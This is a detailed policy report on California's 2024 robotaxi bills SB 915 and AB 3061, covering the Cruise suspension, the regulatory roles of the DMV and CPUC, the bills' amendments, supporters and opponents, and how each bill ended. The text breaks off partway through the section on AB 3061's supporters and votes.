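# California's robotaxi bills after the Cruise suspension: SB 915 and AB 3061

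## Who controlled robotaxis in California when Cruise was suspended

California legislators introduced SB 915 and AB 3061 in 2024 to tighten oversight of robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. SB 915, by Senator Dave Cortese, would have let cities license and limit robotaxi services. AB 3061, by Assemblymember Matt Haney, would have required robotaxi companies to report more of what goes wrong on the road. Neither became law. SB 915 stopped in the Assembly in June 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 3061 that September.

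Both bills followed the suspension of Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street, and three weeks later a state agency ordered its driverless cars off the road. That summer, a second state agency had let Cruise charge fares throughout San Francisco over the objections of the city, which had no power to grant or refuse a permit itself.

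### The DMV and its permits

Before 2012, California had no specific rules for driverless cars and did not prohibit them. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), by Senator Alex Padilla, put the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which registers cars and licenses drivers, in charge of them. It defines an autonomous vehicle (AV) as one with technology that can drive it without a person's active control or monitoring. Lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and similar driver assistance do not qualify. The current definition refers to levels 3, 4 and 5 on the automation scale of SAE, an engineers' association.

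The 2012 law set different rules for testing and for all other use. A company could test if it had $5 million of insurance and a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. For any other use, it had to apply to the DMV and certify, among other things, that it had already tested the technology on public roads and that a separate recorder would keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision. If the car could run with nobody inside, the DMV could add whatever requirements it thought necessary for safety. The law also let the DMV write rules on suspending approvals and on the total number of AVs on the road. It did not mention cities or counties.

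The DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014 and added rules for driverless cars in April 2018, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024), the staff analysis of Cortese's bill. The rules created a testing permit, with a separate version for driverless trials, and a deployment permit for use beyond testing. In June 2024, about 35 companies could test with a driver, six could test without one, and three held a permit for driverless deployment. The rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more and required collision and disengagement reports only under the testing permit, a gap that AB 3061 later tried to close.

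Each deployment permit applies to an "operational design domain", meaning the streets, hours, speeds and weather in which the company has designed the car to drive. A company must go back to the DMV before it enters a new area.

### The CPUC, and why cities license taxis but not robotaxis

To sell rides, a company with a deployment permit also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger carriers as well as utilities. According to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), the DMV determines whether AVs can operate safely on public roads, and the commission regulates paid passenger service. The draft assigns responsibility for problems between robotaxis and fire crews mainly to the DMV.

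The commission started two pilot programs in 2018 in which companies could carry passengers but not charge them. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) then let companies apply to charge fares. An applicant must hold the DMV's deployment permit. For driverless service, it must also submit a Passenger Safety Plan that explains how riders will find the right car, how they can reach the company during a trip and what happens if someone threatens them.

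State law requires every city and county to regulate taxis by ordinance and exempts taxis from CPUC regulation, while limousines and app services such as Uber fall under the commission as "charter-party carriers", according to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *AB 650* (2016). Cities can require permits and car inspections only from taxi companies substantially located in their territory, under the state statute that the City of Berkeley reproduces with its municipal code. Although a robotaxi does the same work as a taxi, the CPUC treats its operator as a charter-party carrier, like a limousine company.

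Before the 2020 decision, Los Angeles and San Francisco transport agencies had tried to change this by proposing a "sandbox", in which a company could run a paid service only with the local government's explicit approval. Cities could then fit the cars into their transport plans, and the state could compare several local models before choosing one. The companies objected that local rules would conflict and overlap, and that the CPUC would be giving up its own responsibility. The CPUC sided with them, warning of a patchwork of regulations and a municipal "veto power". The concern about a patchwork has some merit in the Bay Area, where an ordinary trip can cross several city lines. The objection to a veto mostly restates the proposal, since the cities were asking for a say over the terms of service.

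San Francisco's agencies applied for a rehearing, which the CPUC denied in its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046* (2021). Local powers were mostly limited to police enforcement of traffic law and local ordinances, and each airport's right to decide whether an AV service could operate there.

### The August 2023 vote

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3-1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, a sister company of Google, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, according to the law firm summary Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Both companies could already carry passengers free of charge throughout the city with no driver, day and night, and Cruise could charge in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (CPUC press release, 2023). San Francisco's taxi drivers had argued in 2020 that fares would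 push companies to put AVs out in large numbers before anyone understood the effects.

The city made a similar case for going slowly. Its transport agencies and disability office counted 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars reported in 911 calls between late May and the end of 2022, most involving Cruise vehicles. They described cars that blocked buses and light rail and one that ran over a fire hose. They asked the commission to keep paid service out of downtown and out of peak hours, to let fleets grow only in fixed steps, and to publish new measures of driverless performance at least 30 days before any expansion. Los Angeles went further and asked for its own permitting authority. Thirty-nine groups and individuals wrote in support of Cruise, including the American Council of the Blind and many business associations.

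The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) rejected nearly every point the cities raised. The CPUC found that San Francisco was reopening questions the commission had decided in 2020, and it refused to delegate its authority to any city. It did not cap the size of the fleet, reasoning that the DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability to drive safely. Cruise had reported five collisions under its driverless deployment permit, none with injuries.

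San Francisco had also calculated that Cruise cars had injury collisions far more often than human drivers. The CPUC had the stronger case on this point, because the city had extrapolated from about 790,000 miles of driving, and in three of the four collisions it relied on, the car had a safety driver. But the CPUC also dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" while conceding that its own reporting rules might not yield enough information to judge emerging safety problems. Those rules did not make approval depend on past performance, so better evidence might not have changed the result either.

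San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had opposed the expansion because robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, telling the commission, "I am not anti-technology, I am pro-safety." The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood and caused a traffic jam, the California Globe reported. The city asked the CPUC to pause both approvals and later went to court, where its cases were still pending in May 2024. Meanwhile, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

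### The collision and the suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Market Street in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. This account comes from the California DMV's (2023) suspension order to Cruise.

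Cruise staff met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the order, the footage ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video with the DMV, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

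On October 24 the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of the department's regulations. The DMV suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit on the grounds that an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required an immediate suspension. The dispute over the video mattered because the misrepresentation and the omission both depended on what Cruise had disclosed. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Under the CPUC's rules, the loss of the DMV permit also automatically suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars.

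The Assembly Committee on Transportation later wrote that the DMV did not suspend Cruise until 24 days after the crash. The actual gap, from October 2 to October 24, was 22 days, and the department had the complete video for the last eleven. The committee's larger complaint was that the DMV had never before suspended or revoked a permit because of how the vehicles performed, even after a Cruise car's crash in June 2022 injured two people and led to a recall of 80 vehicles. Instead, the DMV had approved longer hours and higher speeds for the company.

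In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and again called on the CPUC to reverse the August expansion. Cruise announced large layoffs in December 2023, and by June 2024 Waymo was the only company with CPUC authorization for full driverless deployment. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

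### AB 316 and the governor's answer

Ten days before the collision, Newsom had vetoed a bill based on the same distrust of the DMV. AB 316, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a human safety driver in every self-driving truck of 10,001 pounds or more for at least five years. In a provision that anticipated AB 3061, it would also have required manufacturers to report collisions to the DMV within ten days and disengagements once a year, according to *Newsom vetoes bill to regulate driverless trucks* (La, 2023). The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored the bill. Technology companies and business groups opposed it, but the Legislature passed it, with 105 members voting for it and six against.

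The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* describes dissatisfaction with the DMV as one of the main issues in the debate. Laura Friedman, who chaired the Assembly's transportation committee, told a hearing that the DMV "has not done a great job of regulating this space." Newsom had appointed the DMV's director and all five members of the CPUC, one of them a former chief counsel of Cruise.

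Governor Newsom (2023), in *AB 316 Veto Message*, called the bill unnecessary because the Legislature had already given the DMV authority over AVs in 2012. He added that the department could suspend permits to protect the public and would release draft rules for light and heavy vehicles in the coming months. He also ordered the state's labor agency to study the jobs at stake separately. Newsom was right about the DMV's legal power, which it used a month later to suspend Cruise, but he did not answer Friedman's complaint about how the department exercised that power.

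Aguiar-Curry tried again the next year with AB 2286. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called the bill nearly identical to the previous one and again pointed to DMV regulations, which were by then in draft and open for public comment. He added that California was the only state that actively prohibited heavy driverless trucks.

SB 915 and AB 3061 had to go through the same process as these truck bills. A California bill starts in its author's house, where policy committees can amend or stop it, the appropriations committee examines its cost, and the full house votes. The other house then repeats the process, and the first house must agree to any changes. The governor can sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. AB 316 had passed by that margin, but no override followed. SB 1298 had passed easily in 2012. It cleared its two Assembly committees 13-0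 and 12-0, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2012). The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012) shows that the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 33-0 on August 29 and the governor approved the bill on September 25.

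## SB 915: the attempt to give cities licensing power, January to June 2024

Senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, introduced SB 915 on January 9, 2024, eleven weeks after the DMV suspended Cruise. It would have given cities the kind of licensing power that the CPUC had refused to share with them in 2020 and 2023. Hendershot and Conklin (2024), in *Cal Cities-sponsored bill puts local officials in the driver’s seat*, described it as modeled on the state's taxi law. Both work for the League of California Cities, which lobbies for city governments. Cortese had given up the bill's strongest provision by the time the Senate passed it in May, but some people on both sides kept describing the old version.

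### From prior approval to an optional ordinance

Under the introduced version, a company that already had state approval "shall not commence operation" in a city or county until a local ordinance authorized it. Eric He reported in *California bill seeks to slow rollout of robotaxis* (2024) that a company operating without a local permit faced a fine of at least $5,000. A city could have kept robotaxis out by never passing an ordinance. Los Angeles County supervisors Horvath and Hahn, who supported the bill, told their colleagues in *Support for SB 915 (Cortese)* (2024) that it would prevent deployment until the local jurisdiction authorized it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors gave the same reading in *Supporting California State Senate Bill No. 915 (Cortese)* (2024).

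The April 1 version of the bill (California Legislature, *CA SB915*, 2024) kept the requirement. Staff of the Senate Local Government Committee objected to it in their analysis for an April 3 hearing. They pointed out that even a city that welcomed AVs would need time, money and expertise to write an ordinance, and would have to go beyond the state's rules whether it wanted to or not. They suggested making the ordinances optional.

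Cortese canceled that hearing and took the suggestion. The April 11 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 915* (2024), removed the prior-approval rule and the $5,000 minimum fine. Under it, cities and counties could regulate robotaxis if they chose, and a company with state approval could start service wherever they did not.

After the bill failed in June, the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, still described it as prohibiting service until a local ordinance approved it, although that requirement had been dropped in April. The same article includes the objection that the bill affected the state's 15 largest cities and their neighbors, a limit that Cortese added only in May. The Teamsters (2024), who supported the bill, made a similar mistake when they announced on April 17 that municipalities could "opt out" of AVs. A city could no longer keep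 AVs out by doing nothing, although the April text did not yet stop it from passing a ban.

At a hearing on April 23, senators Catherine Blakespear, Bill Dodd and Tom Umberg worried that the bill might amount to a ban, according to *Bill passes committee but lawmakers raise concerns*, a statement by Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed the bill. Dodd and Umberg voted for it anyway. Three weeks later Cortese amended the bill again, limiting licensing power mostly to large cities and prohibiting bans.

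### What the May 16 version would have allowed

In the final text, the California Legislature set the threshold at 250,000 residents. A city of that size could pass an ordinance once a state agency had authorized an AV service there. The ordinance had to create a permit program with all of the following:

- **Fares.** Companies would set their own fares and disclose them to customers, but the city could impose a maximum.
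- **Fleet size and hours.** The city would set "reasonable vehicle caps" and restrict hours of service. A reasonable cap meant a number of vehicles that did not contribute to a "significant and measurable increase in traffic congestion", in the judgment of the local transportation agency.
- **Penalties.** The city would adopt a schedule of fees and a disciplinary process for moving violations and for blocking traffic.

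A city that wanted only to fine robotaxis would also have had to adopt caps and hours limits. Cities could have charged companies enough to cover the program's cost. They could not have banned "the safe operation" of AV services, but the bill did not define how low a cap could be before it counted as a ban.

Smaller cities could act only if they bordered a large city that already had an ordinance, and their own ordinances had to be "substantially consistent" with it. San Francisco, with more than 800,000 residents, could have limited the size of Waymo's fleet to reduce congestion, kept its cars off the streets at rush hour, capped fares and penalized the company when a car blocked a bus. Daly City, which has about 100,000 residents and lies on San Francisco's southern border, would have had to wait for San Francisco to act, and could then have adopted much the same rules but not a stricter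 scheme.

Other supporters lost all the powers the bill would have given them. Palo Alto's mayor, Greer Stone (2024), had written to Cortese on May 6 in strong support of a bill that "restores local control". Ten days later the amendments excluded Palo Alto, which is too small to act alone and borders no city of 250,000. They also excluded every county, including Los Angeles County, except San Francisco, which is both a city and a county.

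Some duties would have applied statewide, whether or not a city passed an ordinance. Every AV service, including delivery services, would have needed an "interoperability or override system" that first responders could use in an emergency. Companies would have had to train first responders to use it and update the training when software changes affected it. In April, Senate Transportation Committee staff had asked for a clear definition of such a system, but the May text still lacked one.

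Passenger services would also have had to use wheelchair-accessible vehicles or prove that they offered wheelchair users an equivalent service, with the same coverage, availability and waiting times. They could have hired another company to provide it. To show that the service was equivalent, they would have had to keep records for five years of trips, refusals, cancellations and waiting times, and publish anonymized data. Cortese added most of these requirements on April 11, the day he gave up prior approval.

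The bill passed the Senate's Local Government Committee 4-2 and its Transportation Committee, which Cortese chaired, 10-5. The Appropriations Committee approved it 5-2, and the full Senate passed it 26-9 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *CA SB915* (2024). That was one vote short of the 27 the Senate would have needed to override a veto.

### Labor, firefighters and cities

The Assembly Committee on Transportation listed two co-sponsors, the organizations that formally promote a bill: the California Labor Federation and California Professional Firefighters. The Senate's analyses also named the City of Oakland, the Teamsters and a transit workers' union. The Labor Federation argued that robotaxis were operating without input from local governments, residents, emergency responders or workers. The Teamsters were as concerned with jobs as with safety. Their April statement praised senators for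 protecting "public safety and good union jobs", and they campaigned for SB 915 together with AB 3061 and the truck bill AB 2286.

Supporters relied on two counts from the San Francisco Fire Department. The Labor Federation cited more than 70 driverless vehicles that interfered with emergency responders in 2023. The League of California Cities cited at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which AVs hampered firefighters or interfered with an emergency response. The periods overlap, so the counts cannot be added together. They are good evidence of a recurring problem, but without the number of trips or the length of the delays, they do not show how common or serious it was. Government Technology's *Robotaxis Escape Local Regulation in California* describes Cruise, by then suspended, as the company blamed for most of the city's robotaxi problems, so the counts are weaker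 evidence of how Waymo was performing by the time the Assembly took up the bill.

The CPUC gave the cities another grievance in March 2024, while the bill was in the Senate, by approving Waymo's expansion into more of the Bay Area and into Los Angeles over local governments' protests. The DMV had approved the expansion in January. Local governments complained to the CPUC that nobody had consulted them and raised concerns about safety and access to data. Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass had already written in November 2023 that cities like hers had "little to no input". The commission answered that the DMV had already approved the new territory and that its own job was only to check that Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan matched. It said the cities should have raised their policy complaints in its rulemaking, the separate process in which it writes general rules.

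San Mateo County Supervisor David Canepa called the decision "egregious". Silicon Valley business groups and some nonprofits for disabled people and cyclists had supported it. The episode was probably the cities' best argument for SB 915. Each agency could give a legally sound reason for not addressing a city's concerns in that proceeding, and the CPUC's rules let its staff approve many later expansions without a vote of the commissioners. The Senate Local Government Committee's staff pointed out that the DMV decided whether a car could drive safely in a city, but not whether the city wanted it outside a school or at a farmers market.

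Local governments disagreed about the bill. Fresno, the town of Danville and the Contra Costa Transportation Authority opposed it. The California Contract Cities Association, which represents 80 mostly small cities, had welcomed the original version in a February letter from its director, Marcel Rodarte (2024). In June, the Assembly committee listed the association as an opponent, along with the City of Norwalk, another earlier supporter. The May amendments, which excluded most small cities, may explain the change, but the listing could also be a clerical error.

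### Industry and disability groups

Waymo, Tesla, Uber, truck makers and dozens of business groups opposed the bill. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and CalChamber jointly argued that it would "nullify the decisions of California's experienced state regulators" and discard a decade of work. The industry also argued that its cars were safer than human drivers, so any delay would lead to more deaths. Chamber of Progress' *Sen. Cortese shelves SB 915 following vocal opposition* estimated that AVs could prevent more than 1,300 traffic deaths over three years. That projection assumes AVs across the whole state, far beyond Waymo's 2024 operations, and Chamber of Progress was campaigning against the bill.

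Disability organizations disagreed about the bill. Disability Rights California supported it, and the bill's findings stated that deployment without accessibility rules had unlawfully excluded disabled people. The National Federation of the Blind of California, the World Blind Union and the United Spinal Association opposed it. They argued that conflicting local rules would slow the spread of a service that many disabled people needed. Blind people can use an ordinary robotaxi, while wheelchair users often cannot, but this difference does not fully explain the split, because United Spinal represents many wheelchair users. The organizations also disagreed about whether strict access rules or faster expansion would help more.

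### The dispute over a patchwork

Under the original bill, each of California's 58 counties and more than 480 cities could have written its own rules. Staff of the Senate Local Government Committee shared the CPUC's earlier worry about a patchwork of rules, because fares and operating hours might change at every boundary and companies would have to persuade each city separately. Supporters replied that cars operating in different places should be able to handle different local conditions.

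Cortese told Government Technology that the 250,000 threshold had dealt with the problem, since smaller neighbors could only copy the larger city's rules. The threshold did reduce the number of possible rulebooks to about fifteen. But San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose could still have adopted three different systems in one metropolitan area, and Los Angeles and Long Beach, which share a border, could have adopted two. The bill also covered freight. Senate Transportation Committee staff had asked whether a self-driving truck on Interstate 5 would have to leave the freeway to avoid a city with an ordinance, and the final text did not settle this.

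Cortese answered the concern that cities could impose bans in disguise by pointing to the bill's explicit prohibition on bans and saying that a mayor who drastically limited robotaxi numbers would face overwhelming public pushback. The second argument was weaker, because a company that has invested in a city needs a legal limit on what the city can do to it, and the public could just as easily have favored a very low cap. The bill's congestion test offered some protection, but the city's own agency would have applied it.

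### The Assembly committee's case against taxi rules

The bill reached the Assembly Transportation Committee, chaired by Lori Wilson, with a hearing set for June 17. The committee's analysis accepted that there were "legitimate concerns" about the DMV and the CPUC but rejected local licensing as a remedy. It reviewed the traditional elements of taxi regulation and took much of its argument from a law journal article, *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*.

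The caps on vehicle numbers mattered most. The Assembly Committee on Transportation argued that a citywide limit restricts cars even where streets are empty, keeps out competitors and can raise fares. It preferred charges for driving in congested areas, incentives for sharing rides and the state's requirement that new AVs be electric. The electric requirement would reduce emissions but not the street space each car takes up. The committee also cited an estimate that Uber and Lyft, which have no caps, accounted for a quarter of San Francisco's congestion and 36 percent of it downtown. The committee was probably right that a congestion charge would work better than a cap, but its proposed amendments would have removed the caps without giving cities the power to impose such a charge. The supporters' case for acting early also had a weakness, since the Senate Transportation Committee's staff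 saw little danger of large numbers of AVs arriving soon while the vehicles were expensive and rare.

The committee had the much stronger argument on fares. Cities regulated taxi fares because a person hailing a cab on the street could not compare prices. A robotaxi passenger sees the price in an app before the trip and can check what Uber charges. The Labor Federation and the League both listed maximum fares among the powers cities should have, but neither answered this argument.

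The committee treated limits on hours as a way to keep tired drivers off the road and concluded that driverless cars did not need them. This missed the reason cities wanted the limits. San Francisco asked for a peak-hour limit in 2023 because of blocked traffic.

The committee said the bill's insurance and inspection provisions duplicated state rules. The DMV already required $5 million of coverage, five times what Uber and Lyft needed, and the CPUC already required an inspection when a car entered service and then every 12 months or 50,000 miles. SB 915 would have let insurance rules vary by city and added an annual inspection at a similar kind of garage. Neither change seems likely to have solved a safety problem, since the incidents in San Francisco came from how the cars behaved in traffic.

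The bill set no maximum for fines, and the committee warned of "policing for profit". It cited a New York Times investigation that found more than 730 American municipalities relying on fines and fees for at least a tenth of their revenue. But by the committee's own account, no California city got more than 10 percent of its revenue from traffic tickets. A cap on fines would have met the committee's objection without removing cities' power to impose them. Supporters were responding to a real problem, since San Francisco's police did not know whether they could ticket an AV for a moving violation or whom to ticket. The committee pointed to AB 1777, a separate bill that would settle this statewide with the same penalties that human drivers faced.

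People book robotaxis much as they book Ubers, which cities also had little control over. The committee credited state regulation of app services with making rides cheaper and easier to find, and it feared that a return to local control would make service worse. Supporters of the bill were more concerned with what happened on the street when a car stalled and had no driver to move it. The committee also overstated the choice when it warned against abandoning "state regulation in favor of local regulation", because a company would still have needed every state approval before any city ordinance applied to it.

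### How the bill ended

The committee recommended striking the whole section that let cities pass ordinances, along with the definition of vehicle caps, the local insurance and inspection provisions, data sharing with cities and the findings about local control. The emergency override, the training for first responders and most of the disability requirements would have stayed.

Cortese had the June 17 hearing canceled, so the committee never voted on the bill or the amendments. When he withdrew the bill, its text still gave cities every power the Senate had approved. The official history on LegiScan lists no amendment after May 16. Some press coverage, including *California Bill Allowing Local Regulation of Driverless Cars Is Amended, Then Shelved* (Blalock, 2024), wrongly reported that committee amendments of June 14 had struck the local powers and that Cortese then shelved what was left.

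Cortese withdrew SB 915 because he expected to lose its local control provisions. In The Sacramento Bee's *California Lawmaker Pulls Bill on Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he blamed "hostile amendments" and said, "So basically, we had nothing left to move forward." Nothing was left of local control, the bill's purpose, but he could still have tried to pass its rules for emergencies and disabled passengers.

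Waymo said the outcome let Californians "continue enjoying the benefits of AVs". Cortese predicted that wider use would bring more injuries and promised new legislation the following year. He later sought statewide standards for remote operation and emergency response in SB 1246, according to his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*.

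## AB 3061: the attempt to widen incident reporting, February to September 2024

Assemblymember Matt Haney, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced AB 3061 on February 16, 2024, five weeks after Cortese introduced SB 915. The bill covered what companies would have to tell the DMV when a car crashed, stalled or needed help, and who else could see that information. It left the licensing of robotaxis to the DMV and the CPUC. The Legislature passed it by wide margins in August, after Haney gave up its fines, its disability reporting and any publication before 2028.

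### What companies had to report in 2024

A company with a DMV testing permit had to report a collision within ten days if it caused injury, death or property damage. It also had to report its disengagements once a year. Neither duty applied under a deployment permit, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 3061* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill. The DMV therefore received less information about a company's cars once they entered regular service. According to the bill's findings, this was because the DMV wrote its 2018 rules mainly with personally owned AVs in mind, and the industry then turned to ride services.

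The CPUC collected data from robotaxi companies every quarter, including miles traveled, waiting times, complaints and incidents that needed the company's attention. The committee's staff saw no indication that the DMV reviewed this data. They also wrote that the data covered only testing, which is hard to reconcile with their citation of the 2020 decision that created paid service.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, had its own reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01, by then amended twice. It covered crashes involving AVs and cars with level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake while a person supervises. The committee gave the reporting deadline as five calendar days. Fines could reach $26,315 a day, or about $131.6 million for a related series of violations. The order covered only crashes, so it did not require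 companies to report a car that blocked a street without hitting anything.

Haney told an April hearing that "the state doesn't have access to the federal reporting data", according to Streetsblog California's *Legislators Tackle AV, School Zone Safety*. He probably overstated this, because his own bill's findings described the DMV's data as inconsistent with what companies gave NHTSA, and nobody could have compared the two without seeing at least some of the federal data. The August version dropped that finding, but the gap in the DMV's own reporting rules did not depend on it.

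The bill first defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required it. This left another gap. Remote staff can help a stuck car without taking over the driving, and a company could reasonably conclude that such help did not count as a disengagement.

### What changed between February and August

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) was much harsher as introduced than when it reached Newsom. The introduced version would have required the DMV to suspend or revoke a company's permits while it was still investigating a suspected reporting violation. Members of the public with direct evidence of an incident could have filed their own reports. If the DMV found one credible, the company would have had 30 days to dispute it or file its own account.

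| | Introduced, February 16 | Amended, April 16 | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and disengagements | Individual reports | Individual reports | Individual reports |
| Traffic violations | All violations | All violations | Citations only, in quarterly summaries |
| Assault and harassment | Individual reports | None | None |
| Disability access | None | Reports of barriers and discrimination, plus data on wheelchair service | None |
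| Stalled cars | No separate report | Stops of at least 90 seconds | Immobilizations of at least 180 seconds, unless the DMV chose a shorter time |
| Fines in the bill | At least $26,315 a day | Up to $26,315 a day, if the DMV chose | None |
| Permit suspension during an investigation | Mandatory | Optional | No provision |
| Reports from the public | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online publication | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days, starting January 2028 |

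In April, Haney removed the requirement to report assaults and harassment from the bill. He told the hearing he did so because other regulations already covered them. The April text of the bill instead would have required companies to report incidents in which a disabled passenger faced a barrier or discrimination. Companies would also have reported how many wheelchair-accessible cars they ran and how long passengers waited for them. The CPUC already collected some of this wheelchair data.

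The communications committee's staff pointed out a practical flaw in the disability reports. A company could report such an incident only if it knew that the passenger had a disability, and it could face heavy fines for unknowingly missing one. Disability groups had asked the CPUC in earlier proceedings to protect passengers from having to disclose a disability. Haney could have avoided most of the problem by limiting the duty to complaints that passengers chose to make.

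The bill still required accessibility data and reports of unplanned stops when it had a Senate hearing on June 25, according to Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2024). On August 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, which holds bills with significant costs, and on August 15 the committee passed it with amendments. By then the disability provisions, the fines, the permit suspensions and the public's right to file reports were gone. The timing suggests that cost explains at least the delay in publication. The final bill also let the DMV charge fees to recover its expenses.

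Losing the fines mattered more than losing the harassment reports. The DMV could still have suspended a company's permit under its general powers, but suspension is a drastic response to a late or incomplete report. The CPUC could impose smaller fines on companies that withheld information, and it was already pursuing Cruise over the October 2023 collision. Cruise had initially offered to settle for $75,000, less than three days of fines at the minimum rate in Haney's original bill.

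The last amendments, on August 23, somewhat broadened the reporting. The California Legislature extended the definition of a disengagement to any case in which "a human intervention is needed" or the technology could not continue driving. This would probably have covered help from remote staff. An immobilization no longer had to be in an active traffic lane, so a car stuck elsewhere on a public road could also count.

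### The final duties

From July 31, 2025, AB 3061 would have required every company with a testing or deployment permit to report collisions and disengagements that happened in autonomous mode on public roads. AGORA's *California AB 3061* (2024), a copy of the final text in an online archive of AI legislation, sets out what each report would have had to contain.

A collision report would have covered events from 30 seconds before the impact until the collision ended, along with the exact time and place, the number of passengers and whether a safety driver was present. It would also have included whatever else the company told NHTSA, apart from personal information. The DMV would have set the deadline, no later than the federal one. Disengagement reports were due at least once a year. They had to identify who or what started the disengagement and explain the circumstances in language a nontechnical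 person could understand.

Every quarter, companies would also have sent summaries of three kinds of data:

- **Miles traveled**, for each vehicle and county, with separate figures for driving with and without a safety driver.
- **Immobilizations**, with the place, the duration in seconds, how the stop ended and whether the car had blocked traffic, a bus lane, a rail track or an emergency vehicle.
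- **Traffic citations** that nobody had dismissed, including tickets for double parking that obstructed public transportation.

These figures would have supplied much of what the San Francisco Fire Department's counts lacked. With the miles and the length of each stop, a city could have compared companies and seen whether one had more incidents only because it had a larger fleet.

The citation data would have been much less useful without AB 1777, a separate bill on traffic enforcement. In June 2024 Streetsblog California reported that police could not cite a car with nobody inside, so a company's driverless cars could have broken traffic laws repeatedly and left it with no citations to report. Under Haney's bill, if both bills became law, companies would report the new notices that AB 1777 created for driverless cars instead of ordinary citations.

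From July 2025, the DMV would have had to keep the reports and give them to state and local transportation authorities on request. It would not have had to publish them online until January 1, 2028, in a machine-readable format and with personal information and trade secrets removed. A company seeking confidentiality would have had to mark the specific passage and prove that it should be withheld, which would have made it harder to withhold a whole report.

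### A robotaxi in front of a fire engine

Suppose a robotaxi operating under a deployment permit stalls in front of a fire engine in San Francisco in March 2026. It hits nothing and stays there for four minutes until a company employee arrives and drives it away.

Under the 2024 rules, the company would not have had to report the stall to the DMV, because the disengagement rule applied only to testing permits. The federal order would not have applied without a crash. The stall might have appeared in the company's quarterly data for the CPUC, but in much less detail than the bill would have required. The fire department could have made its own record, as it did in 2023, and then tried to persuade the state agencies to take it seriously.

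Under AB 3061, the stall would have counted as an immobilization because it lasted more than 180 seconds. In its quarterly summary, the company would have reported the stall's location to within about a meter, its length of 240 seconds, and that it obstructed an emergency vehicle. The employee's intervention would also have made it a disengagement, which required a separate plain-language report within the year. San Francisco's transportation agency could have requested both the summary and the report. The fire department might have needed to go through that agency, since the bill gave access only to transportation authorities. The public would have had to wait until at least 2028.

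If the car had stalled for two minutes, the April version would have treated it as an unplanned stop. The final version would not have counted it as an immobilization unless the DMV had set a threshold shorter than 180 seconds, although it could still have appeared among the disengagements. Two minutes is a long delay for a fire crew, so this change weakened the bill for the incidents that firefighters complained about. A company could also have argued that a car that deliberately stopped for a siren could still drive and so was not immobilized.

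Darius Luttropp of the San Francisco Fire Department told the June hearing that emergency crews had called the companies and reached voicemail. AB 3061 would not have moved a stalled car or directly addressed the unanswered calls, but it would have given the DMV a record of how often cars stalled and for how long.

### Supporters, opponents and votes

The Teamsters promoted AB 3061 with SB 915 and the truck bill AB 2286 as the "CARS" package, short for California Automotive Regulatory Standards. They argued that companies were failing to disclose major incidents and that the DMV had not tracked fault in AV collisions for several years, according to Worthen's *Teamsters-endorsed autonomous vehicle safety bill passes in California Assembly committee* (2024). Teamsters official Chris Griswold said in the same announcement that no AV should operate without a human driver. His position went far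 beyond incident reporting and may have made it easier for the industry to present the package as an attack on the technology.

The communications committee listed ten other supporters in April, including California Professional Firefighters, Consumer Watchdog, San Francisco's county transportation authority and an alliance of the city's taxi workers. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association was the only registered opponent. Opponents called the reporting requirements "unworkable and duplicative." At the June hearing, industry representatives argued against the AV bills collectively, saying the bills would burden both manufacturers and the DMV and cut short the DMV's work on new rules. They also said vehicle safety was a federal matter.

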